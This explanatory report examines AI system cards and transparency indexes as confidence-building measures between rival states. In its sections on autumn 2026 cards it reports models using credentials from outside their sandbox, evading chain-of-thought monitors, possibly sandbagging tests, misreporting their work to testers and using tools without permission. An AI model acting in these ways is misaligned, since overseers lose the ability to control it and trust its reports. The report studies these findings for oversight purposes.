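# Model cards, system cards and other transparency documents as confidence-building measures for frontier AI

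## What the documents are and why they were proposed as confidence-building measures

Model cards and system cards are documents in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe what their models are for, how they tested them, what the tests showed and which faults remain. Companies usually publish one when they release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. In 2023 a group of AI laboratories, scholars and security experts proposed that these documents also serve international security as confidence-building measures, a tool that states used in the Cold War to reduce mistrust between rivals.

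The American company OpenAI launched the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, has sections on the training data, the company's internal use of the models, their abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and safeguards. The card also contains ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and rated only Astra High for self-improvement. Such ratings come from a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

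The ratings are based on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic, for example, put its Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model contained. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. It said this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict, which is a reason to put less trust in the 3.1% figure.

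### How the forms developed

The first of these documents were much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. Its nine authors, most of whom worked at Google, presented the idea at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019. They had in mind a specific failure of commercial face recognition systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that these systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Customers were already using the products by then, with no warning in the documentation.

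Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break down a model's test results by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factory. An average over all women or all Black people hides such a gap, and a model's overall accuracy can hide one too.

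Their template has nine sections:

- model details (developer, date, version, type, license)
- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors, such as demographic groups or lighting conditions, that may change performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, for single groups and for combinations
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

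The model card template was lenient from the beginning. In the section on training data, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that the information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they said the card did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their list of intended readers included practitioners, other developers, organizations choosing a product, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy, but it did not include rival states. The two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

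Engineers at Meta introduced the system card in February 2022 because a record of one model is inadequate for a system in which many models work together. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) defines a system card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), gives the example of an image classifier that one product might use to flag harmful posts and another to recommend pictures. These uses affect people quite differently, and a card for the classifier alone would not show this difference. Meta's pilot explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed, in terms that ordinary users could follow. Its staff already saw that too much detail could help an attacker reverse-engineer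 the system, a difficulty that recurs throughout the later history of these documents.

OpenAI then used the term "system card" for a different kind of document, a report on risks, tests and safeguards. It published system cards for its image generator DALL-E 2 and, in March 2023, for the language model GPT-4. Anthropic uses the term in the same way, and in practice it now means the safety report that accompanies a frontier model.

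Besides cards, developers publish transparency notes and risk reports. Microsoft writes transparency notes for customers of its AI services. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the notes for Microsoft's Copilot assistants as covering the data the product uses, its safety boundaries, the ways it fails and the controls available to whoever deploys it. In a risk report, a developer argues how much danger its models pose as a group, on a schedule that does not depend on any one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, refers readers to a separate Risk Report of August 2026, which the company published with redactions.

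| Form | What it describes | Who writes it | For whom | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model: intended uses, tests, results, limits | The model's developer | Practitioners, buyers, policymakers, affected people | At release, sometimes with later updates | Yes |
| System card | A model with its safeguards and product setting | The model's developer | Researchers, customers, governments, the press | At the release of a frontier model | Yes |
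| Transparency note | A deployed AI service: data, limits, failures, controls | The company offering the service | Customers who deploy or use the service | While the service is on offer | Yes |
| Risk report | The danger from a developer's models as a group | The developer | Outside reviewers, governments, the public | Periodically | Often with redactions |

Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) opens with the risks of malicious use and loss of control, which are subjects for a system card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information" on the model, and the company puts the full results of its risk evaluations in separate safety reports. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that Meta has a library of 22 system cards, most of them about ranking and search on Facebook and Instagram. Even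 close readers mix the terms, as in the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which calls Anthropic's system card "a 200+ page model card". Because the label is a poor guide to the contents, anyone comparing two companies has to compare what each one wrote. This report uses "card" for both types where the difference does not matter.

The text of a card can also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and corrected it two days later, fixing, among other things, several figures that had the wrong model's name. That card has a dated change log that lets readers see what changed, but many others do not. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that version records were ad hoc or missing across the industry, and that documentation was scattered across white papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts.

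### What a confidence-building measure is

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an action meant to reduce mistrust and misreading between rivals. Governments used CBMs widely during the Cold War. They set up direct lines between capitals so that leaders could talk during a nuclear crisis. They also invited foreign observers to watch military exercises, because troops gathering for an exercise can look much like troops gathering for an attack from across a border, and an observer on the spot can report which it is. These measures don't remove any weapons, but they help each side judge what the other's weapons are for. States have also exchanged written data, for instance on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, and these declarations are the closest precedent for model and system cards.

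*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) explains why CBMs appealed to people worried about AI. CBMs can be voluntary and informal, so a few parties can agree on one without negotiating a treaty, then change it as the technology changes or drop it. A modest measure can also become a formal rule later. But nobody has to take part in a voluntary measure, and one like a hotline works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers cited in the paper thought the Chinese side saw this kind of transparency as a disadvantage.

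### The argument of the 2023 workshop

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted the workshop and published its proceedings in August 2023. The 23 named authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Berkeley and policy institutes, and wrote in a personal capacity. Some participants stayed anonymous. None of the named authors listed a government or Chinese institution as an affiliation, which matters for a proposal about trust between rivals. The proceedings listed cards alongside other measures, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks and other ways to show the origin of AI-made content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

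The case for cards as confidence-building measures starts with states' imperfect information about each other's abilities and intentions. Shoker and colleagues hold that misperception played a large part in the bloodiest wars of the twentieth century. AI makes abilities harder to judge, because even a model's developer often learns what it can do only by testing it after training. States resist agreements that expose too much of their own capability, but a card seems to get around that resistance because its author can describe what a model does without giving anyone access to the model or the research details that would let a rival copy it. If rivals know roughly what each other's systems can do and where they fail, they should be less likely to misjudge one another. A card may also work as a costly signal, a statement that is believable because an insincere sender would suffer for making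 it.

For military systems, the participants also wanted cards to cover how people and machines work together, particularly the danger that operators trust the machine too much. Their proceedings cite Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis system at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he trusted the Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. If a card set out such limits in advance, outside observers might recognize that an incident was an accident. The participants also had in mind a recent dispute over a 2021 UN report, which described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon in combat. Experts disagreed about what the drone had done by itself.

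The argument is plausible but brief. To support the claim that cards help policymakers, Shoker and colleagues cite Mitchell and colleagues, who envisaged a page or two about a model such as a smile detector. Shoker and colleagues give no example of a government that acted differently after reading a rival's card. They also assume that laboratories can share safety research while guarding performance research, but the two are harder to separate in a card than in a research plan. A Critical rating for cybersecurity is a safety finding, but foreign governments would also learn from it that an American company has a powerful means of attack. They could be reassured by OpenAI's candor, or they could seek a similar weapon. Workshop participants recognized that information can be destabilizing. They mentioned better sensors, which might expose submarines and so weaken the threat of retaliation on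 which nuclear deterrence rests. Still, they judged that access to accurate information tends toward stability.

Those who proposed cards as confidence-building measures had reservations, starting with accuracy. Cards were attractive because they disclose information about a model without giving access to it, but this makes them hard for most outsiders to verify. In 2023, many cards also reported on a base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it further to be helpful and safe, while the public could use only the later version. A skeptic who ran the same tests would have been testing a different model. Adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their base models can do. A state might, for example, overstate a model's abilities to deter an opponent or understate them to hide a lead.

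A more practical reservation was that developers kept many cards on code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which policymakers seldom visit, and wrote them in a form that people outside machine learning found hard to follow. OpenAI now publishes its cards on its own website, which makes them easier to find, but at two hundred pages they are probably even harder for non-specialists to follow.

Shoker and colleagues thought cards were not enough on their own and wanted to pair them with collaborative red teaming, in which testers from several parties try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. A government that has taken part in such an exercise can compare the card with some of the model's behavior it has seen for itself. Their precedents were a public test of several companies' models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise under a NATO-affiliated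 center that drew more than two thousand experts from thirty-two countries in 2022. Both took place among companies or friendly states. Shoker and colleagues concede that even a simulation can be difficult to organize where trust is low, so joint red teaming is hardest to arrange between rivals, who need it most.

### Disclosed, checkable, acted upon

People who praise or criticize cards often conflate three separate questions. One is whether the developer disclosed a given fact at all. This is the easiest to answer, by reading the card, although a reader can overlook what it leaves out.

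Outsiders may not be able to check what these documents report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier developers. It says that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, and it calls for auditors with access to non-public information. Three of its authors, Miles Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe and Robert Trager, had also signed the 2023 workshop proceedings.

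Transparency documents can also be judged by whether anyone acts differently because of them, such as a developer delaying a release, a customer choosing another product, or a government changing a rule or a plan. A full and accurate card can still fail this test. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi reviewed Anthropic's latest card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological danger, and complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it. The test is stricter for a confidence-building measure, because a rival has to act differently.

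## What the system cards of autumn 2026 disclose

Three American companies released frontier models in the autumn of 2026 and published long documents on the models' safety. In October, Google published a safety report and a short model card for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* covers a later model in the same family, but it consists mostly of benchmark scores and prices, so the Argon documents better show how Google reports danger.

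Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed the documents of all three companies and quotes them at length. According to his *Gemini 4 Argon*, the Argon model card has 14 pages and the safety report has 217. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the assessment of dangerous capabilities does not start until page 71.

Each company limited who could use its model in full. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported that Google introduced Argon on September 30 but gave it first to trusted cybersecurity partners, because the model's skill at finding software flaws would also help attackers. Those partners had the model before its safety report came out in October. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, Fable for everyone and the less restricted Mythos for organizations it has vetted. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*,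 OpenAI planned to offer only a small, separately approved group a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Over 200 pages for the September card on the 5.1 models | Over 70 pages for the September card on GPT-6 Astra | 14-page model card and 217-page safety report |
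| Training data | No meaningful change from earlier cards, according to thezvi | A section on data and training, about one page long in the September card | The usual sources; knowledge ends in March 2026 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Biology, cybersecurity, AI research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; manipulation; AI research |
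| Alignment tests | Sandbox escapes, publishing harmful code, covert abilities | Honesty about its own work, evasion of monitoring | Cheating, overreach, stealth, readable reasoning |
| Safeguards | Filters that hand blocked requests to older models; vetted access to Mythos | Monitoring, changed refusals, tighter access to permissive versions | Filters, monitoring of reasoning and actions, trusted-access program |
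| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Frontier Design | UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Sections on outside testing for biology, cybersecurity and manipulation |
| Stated uncertainty | Suspicion of tests makes real behavior harder to predict | More signs of test awareness; better evasion of monitoring in some tests | Google cannot rule out that Argon is approaching three danger thresholds |
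| Release decision and reasons | Released in two versions; Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment low | Released with what OpenAI calls its strongest safeguards yet | Trusted defenders first, because of its hacking ability |

### What each company looks for

The companies do not test for the same dangers. OpenAI's safety framework tracks three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google also tests whether a model can manipulate people, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to this, twice as many as to cybersecurity. A reader comparing how dangerous Argon and Astra are as persuaders will find a formal assessment only for Argon.

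All three companies disclose little about training data. OpenAI gave the subject one page in its September document, which was many times that length. The largest companies still use the leniency in the original model card template.

The system cards disclose more about safeguards, though in uneven detail. Fable 5.2 uses classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, to block most biology research and attempts to write software exploits. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic described the protection as equally robust. The drop is an improvement if the classifiers have become better at recognizing harmless requests, but a new risk if they have only become more lenient. To tell which, an outsider would need to see how both versions fared against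 the same attacks.

OpenAI disclosed that its 6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi praised OpenAI for reporting this plainly but thought the change solved only part of the problem. Google lists many layers of protection for Argon, including classifiers, searches for suspicious text patterns and probes that read the model's internal activity. thezvi wanted more detail on how these work and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets.

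### Doubts about the tests

Like Mythos 5.2, both Astra and Argon show more signs than earlier models of recognizing when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It casts doubt on most of the other results in the cards, since a model may behave well in a test because it expects to be watched. thezvi quotes a passage in which Argon decided against hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. It reasoned that it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon made the right choice, but that reason might not apply if it thought nobody was watching.

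Evaluation awareness can also make a model look less capable than it is. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the level of danger the company calls High, and slightly better on the harder tests for the Critical level. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi suspects that Astra noticed the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. That is a guess, and differences between the testers' methods could also explain the mixed results.

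The outside testers also reached different conclusions about cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra among the leading models, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The findings are compatible, since GPT-6 Astra was already very capable, but they don't clearly show how much the model had improved.

Developers try to get around the problem by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Argon could often evade it too, but it then did worse on hard tasks. Google says it avoids training Argon directly against its monitors, because a model trained that way could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to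 misbehave.

Anthropic's biology trial raises a different problem, which is how to weigh conflicting results. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

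The time saved suggests that the model helped substantially, but the feasibility scores suggest that its help did not produce a workable plan. Anthropic and thezvi both placed the model below the next biological threshold. A stricter reader could give more weight to the near doubling in time saved.

### One claim in three cards

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on earlier cards from four developers, suggests judging system cards by whether an outside reader can get from a measured behavior to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, the reader has only the company's summary of its own judgment. All three companies assess whether their models speed up AI research, so their answers to that question can be compared step by step. The question matters because faster research could produce stronger models before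 anyone has worked out how to control them.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In the card, the company says it believes that using the model internally does not double the pace of its AI research. thezvi gives the card's best estimate as an acceleration of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the estimate, 32 came out at 2 or more. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore more likely right than wrong on its own numbers, but a one-in-three chance of error is a weak basis for ruling out a danger. thezvi argued that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

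METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had published its own estimate of the acceleration inside Anthropic a few days earlier, putting it at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. That figure was for a newer internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate the company's research, but was uncertain.

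METR's review still requires readers to trust Anthropic, because some of the evidence came from the company. For example, Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR could report this result but not reproduce it. thezvi had the impression that METR ran few tests and relied on nearly anecdotal evidence.

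A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In the update, it stated that it had met the threshold for AI research. The policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a certain acceleration, and the company said it had based its decision on what it expected from future models. The card concerns the current model, so the filing does not strictly contradict it, but people who read only the card did not learn that Anthropic had met the threshold. Investors can sue over a misleading S-1, so a statement there may be more credible than the same statement in a card.

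OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its own model. Astra is the first model with a High rating for AI self-improvement that it has released outside the company. The card describes five tests:

- finding out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs
- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model
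- improving an already-trained model within a fixed budget
- training a model on data from machine-learning competitions

thezvi called the rise on the small-model training test a huge jump, but wanted OpenAI to show more curiosity about why some other scores fell. It is easy to follow the path from these tests to the rating in outline. It is harder to see why Astra qualified and Sol did not. The two models differed substantially on several tests, but they came out very close on OpenAI's index of overall capability. thezvi thought the tests were good enough when combined with experience of using the models inside OpenAI, which outside readers do not have. Outsiders also cannot repeat the first two tests, which depend on OpenAI's own experiments and hardware.

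There is still reason to believe the rating, because OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating. A High rating obliges the company to explain its safeguards and invites more scrutiny. A finding that a model falls just short of a threshold deserves more suspicion, because it makes the release easier.

Google relied on what it calls a holistic assessment, in which a company runs a variety of tests and then judges the results as a whole. thezvi sees the same trend at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and thinks it works only where the people in charge take safety seriously. Google's safety report, which gives the subject about five pages, finds that AI has not significantly accelerated research from end to end but has begun to automate some parts of the work while people stay involved. Because the assessment concerns how Google DeepMind's own researchers work, which no outsider can observe, readers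 depend on Google's word for this claim more than on Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The three answers cannot be put on one scale because Anthropic estimated the pace of its progress, OpenAI scored a model on set tasks, and Google judged how its staff work. According to thezvi, the research group Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same on its general index of AI capability. Yet OpenAI placed Astra above its threshold for speeding up AI research, while Anthropic placed Fable 5.2 below its own in its system card. A foreign government that compared only these ratings might think OpenAI was well ahead, when the two companies may just have set different thresholds.

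The Free Systems project, which compared developers' cards, also found that differences in tests and settings prevent comparison of their results. Two companies that use the same test can still get different scores if one gives its model more time, better tools or more attempts. These choices are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability.

### Length and candor

thezvi has judged other developers' cards against Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, written after OpenAI released that model earlier in 2026, thezvi called its card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and described the testing as thin. More seriously, thezvi argued that the tests might miss a new alignment problem or dangerous ability. thezvi thought the model was probably safe, but based this on a general impression, including other people's reactions to it. A card does little to support the developer's claims if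 a careful reader has to rely on such impressions to judge the model's safety.

In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi repeated the complaint about the next model, finding that its card lacked the kind of alignment examination readers would expect from Anthropic, though the card did disclose that the model lied and overrode users' restrictions. By September OpenAI was publishing much more, so the charge of thinness fits its spring card better than its autumn ones. About 50 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card cover alignment and how well people can monitor the model, with separate sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an AI safety group.

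OpenAI also revised that card six days after publishing it, to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training and how one of them related to the training. The clarification is useful because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. People who read the card in its first days, when press coverage is usually heaviest, did not have these explanations.

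A long report can still leave readers unable to interpret its results. thezvi welcomed Google's 217-page report but found it frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. Google also compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Even if every figure is accurate, readers will come away with too favorable a picture.

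Anthropic makes its case about misalignment as a list of changes from the case it made for the previous model. With Mythos 5.2, it acknowledged that better covert abilities had weakened some of its claims, but judged the evidence strong enough for the conclusion to stand. thezvi liked being able to see what had changed, but worried that a company could dismiss each small change in turn and keep an argument long after the changes together had undermined it. Restating the full case from time to time would guard against this, though it would make the document even longer.

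In a review of GPT-5.5, thezvi proposed that every laboratory run every test that any of them runs. This would make results easier to compare and reduce the chance that a company overlooks a danger its rivals know how to find. It would also cost more, and developers would have to share tests they may want to keep private, since a model can learn the answers to a published test. For the results to be comparable, the companies would also have to agree on test settings.

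### Who writes and approves the cards

The companies write their own cards and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage, from research to internal use to public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the company's public post on the model. None of these reviewers is as independent of the company as an outside auditor would be.

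David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and called the company's culture "broken," according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Outsiders have little means of judging who is right, because a finished system card does not show what its writers disagreed about or wanted to add. But Robinson knew how OpenAI produced its reports, so his criticism gives readers a reason to want outside checks on them.

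OpenAI could support its reply by pointing to its decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* cites Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety training. Jain said that the model followed instructions poorly and was dishonest with testers about what it had done. It also used outside tools and services without asking permission. The company gave up a product launch because of its own test results, so the tests behind its cards can change what it does.

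A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI reported in their system card that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This is a milder form of the dishonesty that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. Together, the decisions to stop GPT-6.1 and release GPT-6.2 give readers a rough idea of how much such dishonesty OpenAI will accept.

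The episode also shows a gap in what a rival can learn from cards. Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, so a model that fails its tests may never have one. News of GPT-6.1 came from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI still plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so a foreign government would have good reason to ask what went wrong.

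## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

The autumn 2026 cards are hard to compare because each company chose its own topics and tests. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton avoid this problem by asking the same 100 questions about every company. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The term is broader than "frontier model", so the index also covers image generators and fairly small models for businesses.

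The index has appeared three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Its scores therefore do not cover cards published in autumn 2026.

### How a company earns a point

The researchers call each question an indicator and award either one point or none for it. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

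The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Baidu were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another did not regard itself as an AI developer. The team compiled reports on six more companies from public documents, with the help of an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight that the team had found, which shows how scattered the documents are.

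Two researchers then independently scored every answer. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion. Companies could contest their draft scores, and many did, in long email exchanges and meetings. The average score rose by 9.71 points at this stage, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process.

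One indicator covers how a company tells users that it trains its model on data from their use of its products. To earn the point, the company has to explain how it notifies users for the five largest sources of such data, for instance through a pop-up or a link to its privacy policy. In the researchers' sample answer, an imaginary company describes its chatbot's pop-up and gives a web address where anyone can see it. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists OpenAI's answer as "Not disclosed" and its score as 0.

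The index scores disclosure rather than good practice, so OpenAI could have earned this point without changing how it treats users' data. An outsider could check the model answer by opening the web page, but for many other indicators, such as the size of the training data, the researchers must rely on what the company says.

### The scores of December 2025

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
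|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
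| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – | Researchers |
| Mean of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 | |

The mean score in 2025 was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and earned every point for inputs. The Stanford center has partnerships with IBM and Google, though Wan and colleagues state that these did not affect the scoring. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it and so have reason to ask how it was made. This cannot fully explain the high scores, since Amazon also sells its models to businesses and scored only 39.

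Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, the first Chinese companies in the index, got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Both scored poorly even though their flagship models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. But they disclosed some things that leading American companies did not. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for computing power, including those for its hardware and training time, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned none. On risks, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60%, DeepSeek 20% and Alibaba nothing.

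American and Chinese readers therefore learn different things from each other's documents, which makes it hard for either side to compare a rival's models with its own. The choice of questions may also explain part of the gap on risks. Wan and colleagues, all based in the United States, acknowledge that their questions may reflect Western assumptions and that Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways.

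### What companies keep to themselves

Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. On average they earned 15% of the points in this area, and eight companies earned none. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact, including how many people and which businesses use them. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power went into the final training run. The developers of the models thought to have needed the most computing power were the most secretive.

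Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as a reason for companies to say little about their data. Google told them that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary.

Wan and colleagues argue that companies can choose to disclose more, since IBM disclosed everything they asked about inputs. That argument is weaker for frontier developers, because IBM probably had less to lose by describing how it built its Granite 3 8B model, which it said cost $10 million in total.

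Companies are more willing to publish test results, and 12 of the 13 companies did so for tests of their models' abilities. But only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score reflects real ability.

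Tests of risk were rarer. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) ran them before release and published the results at release, and only IBM's were reproducible. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published tests of how well their safeguards worked, but outsiders could not reproduce them. Wan and colleagues think commercial incentives explain the difference, because good results on ability attract customers and results on risk can lead to lawsuits.

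Companies also have good reasons to withhold some test material, such as prompts about biological weapons that could help an attacker. They could still give outside testers access and name them, but only five companies named the parties they had hired to assess risks.

### The fall from 58 to 40

Stanford University (2025) announced that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40, but noted that the criteria had changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, reworked 36 and added 55. Nathan Lambert, who had criticized the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), was one of the outside reviewers of the new list.

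Some questions also became harder. A company could previously earn a point for describing what its model could do in terms as vague as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically aimed for in the later stages of training. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points.

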